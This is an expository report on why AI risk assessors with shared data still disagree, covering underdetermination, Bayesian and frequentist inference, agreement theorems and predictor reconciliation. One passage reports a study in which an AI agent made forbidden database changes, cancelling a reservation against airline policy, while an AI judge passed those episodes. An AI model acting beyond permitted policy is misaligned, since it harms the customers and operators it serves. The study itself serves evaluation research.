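# When AI risk assessors share the same data and still disagree

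## What it means for assessors to share data and still disagree

Before a company releases an AI system, someone has to judge how much harm it could do. Developers judge their own systems, and government institutes and independent evaluators judge systems built by others. Each assessor runs tests or reads their results, then states how risky the system is and how confident the assessor is in that judgment. Two assessors can have the same test results, use the same statistical methods, make no errors, and still arrive at different levels of confidence. Sometimes more testing would lead them to agree, but in other cases they could repeat the same tests forever and still disagree.

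Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several conflicting conclusions. Econometricians, who study how to draw conclusions from economic data, have worked out much of the mathematics under other names. The word "model" can be confusing in both literatures, because AI researchers use it for a trained system and statisticians use it for a set of assumptions about how data arose. The terms "AI system" and "statistical model" distinguish these two meanings.

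### Evaluation reports and safety cases

Assessors publish many of their judgments in evaluation reports, which developers also call model cards or system cards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, notes that companies cite test results in these reports to support important claims about how risky a system is. Many of the reports don't explain how the testers ran the tests or how the results led to the judgment. The last item on STREAM's checklist is whether a report describes any notable disagreements over what its results mean.

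A safety case presents an argument as well as results. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a report that uses evidence to argue, in an organised way, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which it will operate. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, divides a safety case into a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument that links the two. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

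Assessors with the same evidence can disagree about the argument connecting it to a safety claim, and that argument is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues point to one published framework in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. Two readers could accept every test result in such a case and still disagree about the missing argument. Feakins and colleagues also object that AI safety cases rely heavily on tests of the finished system, while other industries also trace safety through design and development. Relying more on tests makes a safety case depend more on what can be inferred from them.

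### Four sources of disagreement

Experts can disagree for several reasons at once. In *Why do scientists disagree?*, Dieckmann and Johnson (2019) list incompetence, the limits of human judgment, personal interests and beliefs, choices of method, and the irreducible uncertainty of the world. For AI assessors, it is more useful to sort disagreements by what would resolve them. Some end when the parties exchange data, others when someone corrects a mistake, and others only through bargaining over values. A disagreement over the assumptions that connect data to risk may remain after all three.

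Assessors who appear to share data may be working from different records. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, recorded 2,160 episodes in which an AI agent handled an airline or retail customer's request, and scored each episode in several ways. These included having a second AI system judge the conversation and using the benchmark's own scoring, which compared the final state of the database with a correct answer on file. The AI judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2% of episodes. In one episode, the agent cancelled a reservation against the airline's policy and ended the conversation politely. The judge passed the episode based on the conversation, but the benchmark failed it based on the database.

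Unequal access does not fully explain the results of that study, though. Human reviewers confirmed 11 episodes in which the agent made a forbidden change to the database. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them whether or not it also had the policy document, which is better described as a mistake than as a disagreement.

Public reporting makes the problem of unequal data worse. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes a tool covering 101,843 results on 5,816 AI systems, reports that readers cannot reliably trace an aggregate claim to its underlying evidence. Two assessors who quote the same headline score may therefore have quite different evidence for it.

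Mistakes in reading statistics are common, and *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) catalogues 25 of them. Correcting such a mistake can end a dispute, but one party may also see a mistake where none exists. *A model of faulty and faultless disagreement* examines disagreements between researchers and the policymakers they advise. It separates cases where someone misunderstood the evidence from faultless cases, where both understood it but weighted it differently, each in a permissible way. Even in a faultless case, the researcher may conclude that the policymaker misunderstood the evidence.

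Assessors who agree on the size of a risk can still disagree about what to do because their values differ. Two assessors might accept that an AI system will fail three times in 10,000 uses, but only one might find that rate tolerable. Values also affect how much proof an assessor demands. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, observes that medical trials conventionally hold the chance of a false alarm to 5% while allowing a 10–20% chance of missing a real effect, and that the theory of hypothesis testing offers no rationale for those figures. An assessor who is especially worried about missing a danger would choose different figures.

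Values may divide people less than the tone of the debate suggests. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used AI systems to break down the arguments about AI risk made on one long-running interview podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed about forecasts and causes, but rarely about current facts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agreed on the present state of the technology and both treated human extinction as unacceptable. Arguments about AI companionship were more about values and definitions. Guests on one podcast are a narrow sample, and their public arguments may not match their private reasoning, but the pattern is consistent with people sharing facts and values and still disagreeing about causes and forecasts.

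That source is assumptions, the only one this report considers from here on. Manski summarizes the logic of empirical inference as assumptions + data → conclusions. Assessors who combine the same data with different assumptions can reach different conclusions even when they have made no mistakes, withheld no data and care about the same harms.

### The statistical terms, on an invented case

Take an AI system that answers 10,000 test prompts without a single failure. The case is an invented illustration, and so are its numbers. Once the system is in use, 98% of the inputs it receives resemble the test prompts; call these familiar. The other 2% do not, and these are the unfamiliar inputs. If the system fails on familiar inputs at rate p and on unfamiliar ones at rate q, the risk per input is

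R = 0.98p + 0.02q.

Every test prompt was familiar. The results therefore bear on p and carry no direct information about q.

Even learning about p requires assumptions. A simple statistical model treats each test prompt as an independent random draw from the familiar inputs, with the same chance p of failure each time. The probability of 10,000 straight passes is then (1 − p)^10,000. Statisticians call this quantity, viewed as a function of p, the likelihood. It is about 37% at p = 0.0001 but only about 0.005% at p = 0.001, so a clean run would be very surprising if p were as high as 0.001. The likelihood is the probability of the data given a value of p, and Greenland and colleagues warn against reading it as the probability that p has that value.

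Frequentist statistics follows that restriction. Its probabilities describe how often something would happen over many repetitions, and it assigns none to p itself. Its usual summary of uncertainty is the confidence interval, a range from a procedure that covers the true value at a stated rate in repeated use, if the statistical model is right. After 10,000 clean passes, a 95% interval for p that starts at zero runs up to about 0.0003, because a system with that failure rate would have only a 5% chance of 10,000 clean passes. The 95% is the rate at which the procedure's intervals cover the true value, not the probability that p lies in this particular interval. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* identifies the second reading as one of the most common misinterpretations.

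Bayesian statistics does assign probabilities to p. The assessor starts with a prior, the probabilities they assign to the possible values of p before seeing the data. They then multiply the prior at each value by the likelihood and rescale so that the total is one. The result is the posterior, their probabilities after taking the data into account. Two Bayesians with the same test results and the same statistical model have the same likelihood, but their priors can still differ.

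Part of the remaining doubt about p is sampling error, which comes from having finitely many observations. A somewhat unsafe system might have passed by luck. A run of 100,000 clean passes would make that less likely and lower the upper end of the interval to about 0.00003.

No such run would help determine q. To separate the two problems, the economist Tjalling Koopmans proposed a thought experiment in 1949, which Manski recounts. We imagine that the observer already knows the full probability distribution of the observations, as if from unlimited data, and ask what is still unknown. A quantity is identified if such data would reveal its value, given the assumptions. The failure rate p is identified, but q is not without some further assumption, and so neither is R.

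Surveys pose the same problem. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) cites a 67.1% household response rate for a major US government survey in July 2025. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of respondents answer yes to some question. Nobody knows how the non-respondents would have answered, so the true share of yes in the population could be anywhere from about 40%, if they would all have said no, to about 73%, if they would all have said yes. That range is the identified set, which contains the values that would remain possible even with unlimited data of the kind collected. Its width equals the share of people who did not answer, about 33 percentage points, so interviewing more people at the same response rate does not narrow it.

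The same arithmetic applies to R, with unfamiliar inputs taking the place of non-respondents. Even unlimited tests on familiar inputs would only narrow R to a band 0.02 wide, which is much larger than the 0.0003 bound on p. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) describes the general pattern for large samples. Sampling uncertainty shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, while the ambiguity from incomplete identification stays constant and eventually dominates.

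### Waiting for more data, or needing different data

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* introduces the subject with a shopping example. Someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. Whether the puzzle can be solved depends on what other information is available.

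Some underdetermination is transient, meaning it lasts only until more evidence arrives. If the invented system had passed only 100 prompts, one assessor might have put p at 0.01 and another at 0.0001, and a clean run would not have been surprising on either estimate. After 10,000 clean passes, the higher estimate is untenable, even without any new kind of test.

At the other extreme, philosophers discuss rival theories that no possible evidence could separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Bas van Fraassen's example from Newtonian physics, in which a universe at absolute rest and one drifting at constant velocity produce exactly the same observations. The uncertainty about q is less drastic, because a good batch of unfamiliar prompts would begin to remove it, though no number of familiar ones will. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued similarly in 1991 that what people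 can observe changes as instruments improve, so evidence may later separate two scientific theories that it cannot separate today.

Dominitz and Manski say that an identification problem can be resolved only with a different type of data or an assumption. For a survey, the different data might be administrative records on the people who did not answer. For an AI system, it would be tests on inputs unlike those already tried, which is hard in practice because testers must first work out what those inputs will look like. When they cannot, assessors rely on an assumption, whether or not anyone writes it down.

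Current guidance on AI testing deals with part of this. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards agency, separates an AI system's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from its accuracy across a larger set of similar questions. The second figure needs wider confidence intervals because the test questions are only a sample from that larger set. Both figures cover only questions similar to those in the test, whereas q concerns inputs beyond those. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write that researchers do not yet know how far evaluations generalise.

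### Three assessors

Three assessors, A, B and C, receive the invented results. They all accept the 10,000 clean passes, the split between 98% and 2%, and the formula for R, and they start from the same prior for p. They disagree only about q.

Assessor A assumes that q equals p, meaning that the system fails as often on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones. This assumption lets A use the tests to estimate the whole of R. Survey researchers make the same kind of assumption when they treat data as "missing at random", meaning that the people who did not answer resemble those who did. Dominitz and Manski consider this well founded when a known random process decides what goes missing, as in an ideal randomised trial, and often implausible elsewhere. The unfamiliar inputs are missing from A's tests because they differ from the test prompts, not because a random process left them out, so A needs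 a separate reason to think that the difference does not change the failure rate.

Assessor B's prior for q is Beta(1,9). Beta distributions are a standard family of priors for rates between zero and one. The average of a Beta(a,b) distribution is a/(a + b), so B expects q to be about 0.1. B thinks q is equally likely to be above or below about 0.07, and gives it only about a 0.2% chance of exceeding 0.5.

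Assessor C has a uniform prior, Beta(1,1), which treats every value of q from zero to one as equally likely and has a mean of 0.5. Both B and C treat q as independent of p, so the clean record on familiar inputs gives neither a reason to revise their view of q.

B and C are closer than they seem. Each pass on an unfamiliar input adds one to the second number of a Beta prior, so C would hold exactly B's opinion after seeing the system handle eight unfamiliar inputs without a failure. Nobody has made those observations. B might defend the lower figure by citing experience with other AI systems, and C might reply that this system is too new for the comparison to count. Dominitz and Manski would object to both, since they argue that researchers who place a prior over missing data commonly have little credible basis for choosing it.

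## The case that shared data should bring agreement

Many statisticians would not expect B and C to disagree for long, because they see a prior as only a starting point that matters less as the shared record grows. Parmigiani (2012) writes in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* that all rational and "not too opinionated" agents will agree, given enough common data. Frequentists, who use no priors, have reached a similar conclusion. They argue that when two sets of predictions conflict, the conflict shows where to look for an error in at least one of them.

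### Merging of opinions

Parmigiani's line summarizes a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. Two assessors watch the same endless stream of results, such as passes and failures on test prompts. Each starts with a probability for every course the stream could take and updates by Bayes' rule as results arrive. Blackwell and Dubins proved that if neither assessor gives probability zero to anything the other thinks possible, each can be certain in advance that their predictions will converge. The largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event in the rest of the stream will shrink to zero as results accumulate.

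The proof compares how well the two assessors predicted the results so far. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an open-source economics project, does this with a ratio, Z, which is the probability the first assessor gave in advance to those results divided by the probability the second gave them. If the first assessor thought a failure twice as likely as the second did, a failure doubles Z. By the second assessor's own probabilities, the expected next value of Z always equals its present value. This makes Z a martingale, and a martingale that cannot fall below zero must settle towards a limit. Once Z has almost stopped moving, the two assessors must be giving almost the same probabilities to whatever comes next, because any real difference would move it again. The condition about zero probabilities keeps the limit above zero. Without it, Z could keep halving forever while the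 forecasts stayed just as far apart.

In one of QuantEcon's simulations, a coin lands heads 65% of the time. A sceptic with a Beta(1,8) prior starts by giving heads an 11% chance, and an optimist with a Beta(8,1) prior gives it 89%. After 600 flips their forecasts for the next flip differ by about one percentage point. The gap d falls more slowly, from 0.99 to 0.23, because it also covers events in the distant future, such as whether the long-run share of heads exceeds 64%. (For a coin with one fixed bias, the convergence strictly follows from a different result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem applies when the bias is itself a random draw from one of the priors.)

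The amount of data needed for agreement depends on what the assessors thought unlikely. QuantEcon also drew 80 coins from the sceptic's prior and flipped each 2,000 times. After 500 flips, d was below 0.30 for only 14% of the coins, and after 2,000 flips for 68%. The five coins for which d fell most slowly had a chance of heads below four in a thousand, a range the optimist had considered very unlikely. The invented AI system probably fails on familiar inputs less often than four times in a thousand, so an assessor who began by expecting frequent failures could take a long time to change their mind.

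The condition is also stronger than it looks. Suppose one assessor is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time, and another is certain that it lands heads 75% of the time. Both give some probability to every finite run of flips, so neither will ever see a record that the other thought impossible. But each is certain of a different long-run share of heads, and so gives probability zero to the share that the other expects. Their forecasts for the next flip stay 45 percentage points apart however long they watch.

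B and C are more open-minded. Their priors for q, Beta(1,9) and Beta(1,1), both give some weight to every failure rate between zero and one. Suppose testers found a way to run 1,000 unfamiliar inputs and saw 50 failures. B's estimate of q would move from 10% to 5.05%, and C's from 50% to 5.09%, so the choice between their priors would hardly matter. But this agreement covers only forecasts of further results in the stream that both assessors watch, and they can agree on all of those while still disagreeing about risk.

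### Aumann's agreement theorem

While Blackwell and Dubins's assessors have different priors and the same data, the mathematician Robert Aumann in 1976 considered people with the same prior and different data. He proved that if their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, the posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge is a demanding requirement, because each person must know the other's posterior, know that the other knows this, and so on without end.

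*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives a short proof. The two people's common knowledge leaves open a set of possible situations. The first person's private information divides this set into parts, and she knows which part she is in. Her posterior must be the same in every part, say 30%, or it would not be common knowledge. The event therefore has a 30% chance in the set as a whole. The same reasoning applies to the second person's posterior. Both posteriors are the probability of the same event in the same set under the same prior, so they must be equal.

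Two people can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. In one of Liang's examples, one person's posterior is 1/2, the other's is 1/3, and each knows the other's. This is possible because the second person cannot tell whether the first knows the 1/3 figure.

John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that two people with a common prior who keep announcing their posteriors to each other will agree after finitely many rounds, provided there are finitely many possibilities. In Liang's example, Bob announces 1/3 and Carly announces 1/2, and neither learns anything from the other's first announcement. Bob then repeats 1/3. Carly realises that he would have changed his mind if he had seen the other evidence that could have led him to 1/3, so she works out what he did see and moves to 1/3 herself. People can agree this way without using all their evidence. In another example,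 both people start at 1/2 and stay there, although pooling their information would have made them certain.

All this could help assessors whose records differ, such as a developer with internal logs and an outside reviewer without them. It helps less when assessors already share their data. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023) point out in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that if such assessors also share a prior, they agree at once, because the prior and the observations together determine the posterior.

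If their priors differ, they need not agree. B can tell C that q is probably near 10%, C can reply that 50% is a better guess, and neither remark contains anything new about the AI system. They could repeat this forever without breaking any rule of Bayesian updating, though that doesn't settle whether both would be rational. In 2013 the game theorist Ziv Hellman proved a weaker version of the theorem, which says that if priors are close, posteriors that are common knowledge must be close too. B's and C's priors are far apart, so this gives them little help. Aumann's theorem does identify the source of their dispute, because two Bayesians who have made no mistakes, and whose differing posteriors are common knowledge, must have started from different priors.

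Disagreeing openly can also cost money. Roth and colleagues cite a 1991 result by Robert Nau and Kevin McCardle, who showed that a third party can profit from two people who disagree about probabilities and are willing to bet. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the AI system fails on the next unfamiliar input. B thinks the ticket is worth 10 cents and would sell one for 20 cents. C thinks it is worth 50 cents and would buy one for 40 cents. A dealer who buys from B and sells to C makes 20 cents whether or not the system fails. B and C have a reason to bring their estimates closer together, but the bet doesn't show which of them should move. No one can settle the ticket until they see how the system handles an unfamiliar input.

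### Reconciling two predictors

Roth and colleagues address the question without using priors. They start from two predictors, rules that assign every case a probability of some outcome. For an AI system, the cases might be prompts and the outcome a failure. Nobody can check the probability for a single run of a prompt, because the system either fails or doesn't. But anyone with the results can compare a predictor's average prediction over a large group of prompts with the share on which the system failed. Roth and colleagues measure overall accuracy by the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, counting a failure as one and a pass as zero.

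Before the procedure begins, the two parties choose two tolerances, ε and α. Their predictions count as disagreeing if they differ by more than ε, and the parties accept disagreement on less than a fraction α of cases.

1. Collect the cases on which the two predictions differ by more than ε. If these make up less than α of all cases, stop.
2. Split them into the cases where the first predictor gives the higher figure and the cases where the second does.
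3. In each part, compare each predictor's average with how often the outcome occurred. Find the predictor and part with the worst error, measured as the squared error times the part's share of all cases.
4. Shift that predictor's figures in that part by the size of the error, so that its average there matches the outcomes. Go back to step 1.

In an invented example with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the first predictor gives a failure probability of 0.30 on 20% of prompts, and the second gives 0.10. They agree on the rest. The system fails on 12% of the disputed prompts, so the first predictor is off by 0.18 and the second by 0.02. The procedure lowers the first predictor's estimate to 0.12 on those prompts, which improves its Brier score by 0.2 × 0.18², or about 0.006. The two predictors now differ by only 0.02, so the procedure stops.

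The first predictor's owner can adopt the corrected predictor without compromising, because it is more accurate than the old one on data the owner accepted from the start. This is the procedure's main advantage over averaging or voting, where one side may give way without any reason to think it was wrong.

The number of steps has a limit. While the predictors still disagree on at least α of the cases, one of the two parts must contain at least α/2 of all cases. In that part their averages are at least ε apart, so at least one of them is ε/2 or more away from the observed frequency, whatever that is. Correcting it lowers a Brier score by at least (α/2) × (ε/2)², which is αε²/8. Roth and colleagues round each correction slightly, which helps them extend the result from a sample to the population behind it, and this leaves a guaranteed improvement of αε²/16. Since neither Brier score can go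 below zero, the number of steps is at most

(B₁ + B₂) × 16/(αε²),

where B₁ and B₂ are the two starting scores.

The procedure also needs data that neither party used to build its predictor, drawn independently from the population of interest. If the parties accept a probability δ that the guarantee fails, they need on the order of log(1/δ)/(α³ε²) cases, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. This number does not grow with the complexity of the predictors or the amount of detail recorded about each case. For comparison, estimating a single failure rate to within ε, in one group that makes up a share α of the population, takes about log(1/δ)/(αε²) cases.

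In practice the procedure takes far fewer rounds than the theoretical limit. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, tested it on five data sets on subjects such as credit, income and criminal reoffending. They built pairs of predictors with similar accuracy whose predictions differed by more than 0.2 on at least 5% of cases. Some pairs used different methods on the same data, while others used one method on separate sets of cases or separate sets of facts about each case. Across 4,517 runs the procedure never took more than seven rounds, while the limits ranged from 344 to 5,256. It removed the disagreement completely in nearly all the runs.

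The predictions the parties agree on can still depend on how they reconcile their differences. When Behzad and colleagues reconciled a collection of predictors one after another, two different orderings on the same data set produced squared errors of 0.155 and 0.146. Roth and colleagues likewise guarantee only that the parties will agree, not that they will be right. If it rains on half of all days at random, no record of rainfall can show whether every day had a 50% chance of rain or whether the wet days were fixed in advance.

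Predictors can also come to agree without any exchange between their owners. In *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026) study predictors that separate teams train on independent samples from the same population. They start from the fact that averaging two predictors gives a squared error below the mean of their squared errors, by a quarter of the mean squared difference between them. If one predictor gives 0.3 on every case and another gives 0.1, for example, the squared error of their average is 0.01 below that mean, whatever the outcomes are. Large disagreement therefore means an easy improvement is available. If neither team could do much better with a somewhat larger predictor of the same kind, their predictors must already be close.

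Eaton and colleagues prove such bounds for four common training methods, including neural networks, on the assumption that training finds something close to the best network of a given size. Their predictors can agree without being accurate. If almost everything the two teams could build is useless, both predictors will do equally badly and still agree.

### Multicalibration and the single case

Reconciliation checks a predictor only on the cases where a rival disagrees with it. A broader test is multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. A predictor is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if its average prediction within every group is close to the observed frequency there. The groups can overlap, and for an AI system they might include prompts in French, prompts about chemistry and prompts longer than a thousand words. Anyone with enough data can bring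 a predictor up to this standard by correcting it on one failing group after another, and every correction makes it more accurate. The amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but rare groups require much more data.

Two multicalibrated predictors can pass every check anyone has thought of and still differ widely on many cases. Roth and Tolbert (2025) call this the "statistical evidence paradox" in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*. Their solution is to use the disagreement as a further check. The cases on which one predictor gives much higher figures than the other form a new group, and at least one predictor's average must differ from the frequency observed in that group. They estimate that it takes roughly 34,000 cases, ignoring constant factors, for two fairly accurate predictors to agree to within 0.05 on 95% of cases.

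This works for predictions made in bulk. For a single case, Roth and Tolbert concede that the ambiguity remains, and they illustrate it with a puzzle from legal philosophy. About 1% of the crowd at a rodeo paid for admission, but 90% of the former Boy Scouts there did, as did 67% of the Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout in the crowd. The chance that he paid could be 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on which group one uses, and the records contain no other Canadian former scouts who could settle it.

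Roth and Tolbert claim that ambiguities like Alfred's cannot add up to widespread disagreement across a large population. Some questions about AI risk concern large populations, such as how often a system will fail over a year of use. Others, such as whether a particular system will contribute to a particular disaster, are more like the question about Alfred.

### Outcomes from the disputed region

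The third step of the reconciliation procedure requires someone to look up how the disputed cases turned out. B and C disagree about unfamiliar inputs, and the record contains no outcomes for those. B and C predict 10% and 50% for them, so at least one prediction must be wrong by 20 percentage points or more, but nobody can tell which one to correct. If someone applied the procedure to the 10,000 recorded results instead, it would stop at step 1, because B and C make identical predictions for familiar inputs.

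Roth and colleagues assume, in a footnote, that the sampling process correctly represents the population of interest. If it doesn't, two predictors can agree on 99% of cases like those in the sample and still conflict on many of the cases that matter. Behzad and colleagues easily satisfied this assumption in all their tests, because they drew the cases for building, reconciling and testing the predictors from the same data set, with the outcomes already recorded.

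A representative sample alone would not solve the problem. Behzad and colleagues set α at 5%, and unfamiliar inputs make up only 2% of the invented system's use, so B and C would count as agreeing from the start. Yet most of the risk they expect comes from those inputs. These contribute 0.002 expected failures per input on B's figures and 0.01 on C's, compared with at most about 0.0003 from familiar inputs, based on the test results. Lowering α to 1% would make their disagreement count, but it would take about 125 times as many cases because the data requirement grows with 1/α³.

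Roth and colleagues suggest handling the few cases that remain in dispute separately, for example by sending them to a panel of experts. A parole board could do that, but the approach is less useful to AI risk assessors, because rare cases may account for most of the harm and the experts may be the people who disagree.

Results from just 100 randomly chosen unfamiliar inputs would do far more. They would give the failure rate on such inputs to within about 10 percentage points, which is enough to rule out B's figure or C's. Once the system was in use, roughly 5,000 inputs would include that many unfamiliar ones, but the assessors would then be learning about q from the failures they had hoped to prevent.

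Someone who expects shared data to bring agreement could reply that results from familiar inputs carry some information about results from unfamiliar ones. B and C treat p and q as independent, but if they both adopted a statistical model that linked the two, every clean pass would lower both of their estimates of q. With a strong enough link, the 10,000 passes might bring those estimates close together. B and C would then agree because they had accepted the same link, and they could not tell whether it was right from familiar inputs alone.

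## The frequentist case that a good fit does not settle confidence

Analysts can check many assumptions against data they already have, though they can't do this for a link between p and q. An analyst can fit a statistical model, compare its predictions with the results, and treat it as acceptable if chance could explain the differences. Two assessors whose models both pass this test of fit might expect to reach similar conclusions.

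Copas and Eguchi (2018), in *Strong model dependence in statistical analysis*, show that two statistical models can fit the same data and still lead to different conclusions. They imagine a medical journal that receives a paper reporting that a new drug works. One referee repeats the author's analysis and confirms it, but a second referee applies a different model to the same data and finds no significant effect. The author and the second referee can both show the editor that their models fit. If neither has any other argument, Copas and Eguchi think the editor has good reason to reject the paper, because its result depends on an arbitrary choice of model.

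### Heart disease at one level of blood pressure

Copas and Eguchi's main example is a textbook table of 1,329 people grouped into four levels of blood pressure. Heart disease affected 20 of the 408 people at the lowest level (4.9%), 28 of 555 at level 2 (5.0%), 20 of 224 at level 3 (8.9%) and 24 of 142 at the highest level (16.9%). They ask what the risk is at level 3.

The simplest analysis uses only the 224 people at that level. Copas and Eguchi work in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of having the disease divided by the chance of not having it. They estimate the log-odds at −2.30, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.75 to −1.85, which corresponds to a risk between 6.0% and 13.6%. This analysis requires no assumption about how risk at one level relates to risk at another.

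Analysts usually want a narrower interval, and they can get one by using the other 1,105 people as well. A common choice is logistic regression, which gives each level i a score xᵢ and assumes that

log-odds at level i = α + βxᵢ.

With the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, each step up in blood pressure adds the same amount to the log-odds. The interval shrinks to between −2.48 and −2.00, or a risk of 7.7% to 11.9%. To check the fit, Copas and Eguchi use the chi-squared test, which squares the gap between each observed and predicted count, divides by the predicted count and adds up the results. The total is 2.99, and the statistical model would fail the test only if the total were above 5.99.

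The table does not require equally spaced scores. Another choice gives the three lowest levels the same score, so that risk rises only at the highest level. Levels 1, 2 and 3 then share a single rate of 5.7%, because 68 of the 1,187 people in them had the disease. The interval for the log-odds runs from −3.04 to −2.56, which corresponds to a risk of 4.6% to 7.2%. The chi-squared total is about 5.2, so the model fits worse but still passes the test.

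| Statistical model | Assumption linking the levels | 95% interval, log-odds | 95% interval, risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 alone | None | −2.75 to −1.85 | 6.0% to 13.6% |
| Equally spaced scores | Log-odds rise by the same amount at each step | −2.48 to −2.00 | 7.7% to 11.9% |
| Rise only at the top | Levels 1 to 3 share one risk | −3.04 to −2.56 | 4.6% to 7.2% |
| All acceptable scores combined | Risk never falls as blood pressure rises | −3.04 to −1.68 | 4.6% to 15.7% |

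The intervals from the two logistic models do not overlap. Fit cannot always decide between such models, because Copas and Eguchi also found many pairs of acceptable scores with the same chi-squared total and separate intervals. The last row combines the intervals from every acceptable set of scores, and the result is wider than the interval from level 3 alone. Each added assumption narrows the interval for the analyst who adopts it, but analysts can defend a wider range of answers because they can choose different assumptions.

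A different data set showed the same pattern. Copas and Eguchi predicted body fat from 13 facts about each of 251 men, such as age, height and wrist size. Analysts often simplify such predictions by keeping only some of the facts, and 1,473 of the 8,191 possible subsets passed the standard test of fit. Two of these subsets included chest, abdomen and wrist measurements, but one added age and the other added height. For men with a particular set of measurements, the subset with age gave an interval of 13.67% to 15.84% body fat, and the subset with height gave 15.98% to 17.45%. Copas and Eguchi saw no good reason to prefer either subset.

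### How far apart acceptable statistical models can be

Copas and Eguchi go on to prove that these examples are typical. They start from a base model, the most general one the analysts are prepared to consider. In the heart-disease example, it gives each level its own risk. Call the quantity of interest φ. With n observations, the base model gives an estimate φ̂ and a 95% interval of

φ̂ ± 1.96σ/√n,

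where σ measures how much individual observations vary for this purpose. A narrower statistical model M adds assumptions. It replaces σ with a smaller number σ_M, so its interval is shorter, but it also moves the estimate. In large samples the size of that move is

z × √(σ² − σ_M²)/√n,

where z behaves like a draw from the standard normal distribution if M is correct. The most direct test of whether M suits φ is therefore to accept it when z lies between −1.96 and 1.96.

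The highest value that M's interval can reach while M still passes is

φ̂ + (1.96/√n) × [√(σ² − σ_M²) + σ_M].

The first term in the brackets is the furthest the estimate can move without failing the test, and the second is the half-width of M's interval, in the same units. Stronger assumptions increase the first and reduce the second. Their sum is largest when σ_M² is half of σ², which makes each term about 0.71σ and the total √2 × σ. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the combined range of all acceptable intervals is √2 times as wide as the base interval, or about 41% wider.

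Most tests of fit give an even wider range. The chi-squared test checks for every kind of departure at once, so a statistical model can fit well overall but badly in the one respect that matters for φ. The factor of √2 is therefore a minimum. For heart disease, the combined range was about 1.5 times as wide as the base interval, and for body fat it was 1.7 times as wide. Stricter tests reduce the minimum only slightly. Rejecting statistical models at the 10% level instead of the usual 5% lowers it from 1.41 to 1.31.

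Copas and Eguchi also prove that, for any value of φ, some acceptable statistical model rejects it. Two very restrictive statistical models can both pass the test while giving short intervals that don't overlap, one near the top of the base interval and the other near the bottom, so every value lies outside at least one of them. An assessor who wanted to rule out a particular failure rate could therefore always find an acceptable statistical model that did so. The proof allows for a very wide range of statistical models, including some that no sensible analyst would propose. But even among the ordinary ones in the two examples, no value lay inside every acceptable interval.

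Requiring every acceptable statistical model to agree before rejecting a value would be too strict. Under the direct test above, analysts who followed that rule would wrongly reject a true value only about 0.55% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Using the base model alone would be better.

These results hold for large samples and under certain regularity conditions:

- The base model has a fixed number of parameters and a likelihood that varies smoothly with them.
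- Every other statistical model is a smooth restriction of the base model with fewer parameters.
- φ is a smooth function of the base model's parameters.
- The test of fit can detect departures in any direction.

Copas and Eguchi exclude cases where φ is not identified, such as those with missing data or hidden confounders (unrecorded factors that distort an apparent cause-and-effect relationship).

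They advise analysts to keep checking fit but to stop treating it as sufficient. An analyst should also have a reason from outside the data for choosing a particular statistical model. For heart disease, that might be medical evidence that risk rises steadily with blood pressure. Without such a reason, the analyst should drop the extra assumptions and report the base interval, here 6.0% to 13.6%. Two assessors who disagree could both do this and reach the same answer, though it would be less precise.

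### Larger samples when the quantity is identified

The risk at level 3 is identified, since unlimited data of the same kind would determine it. In the formulas above, the width of each interval and the largest gap between acceptable estimates both shrink in proportion to 1/√n. With 100 times as many observations, both would be ten times smaller. The gap therefore approaches zero as n grows, but its ratio to the interval width stays the same.

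Suppose the heart-disease study had included 132,900 people, with the same proportions in every cell of the table. The interval from level 3 alone would run from about 8.6% to 9.3%, and the acceptable statistical models would together cover at least 8.4% to 9.5%. Two assessors could still publish 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap, but they would disagree by only a fraction of a percentage point, too little to affect most decisions.

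They would also have to give up their old statistical models, because in the larger study the chi-squared totals for the two logistic models would be about 299 and 524, and both would fail. *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World* (Lindsay and Liu, 2009) starts from the premise that nearly every statistical model is false and so will fail once the sample is large enough. Lindsay and Liu fitted a bell curve to the blood pressures of 1,239 women. The data looked close to the curve except at the extremes, yet a standard test rejected it. The same test rejected the curve in only 13% of random subsamples of 100 women, and in about half of subsamples of 315. The gap shrinks because, with larger samples, the cruder models are rejected and only those close to the truth remain.

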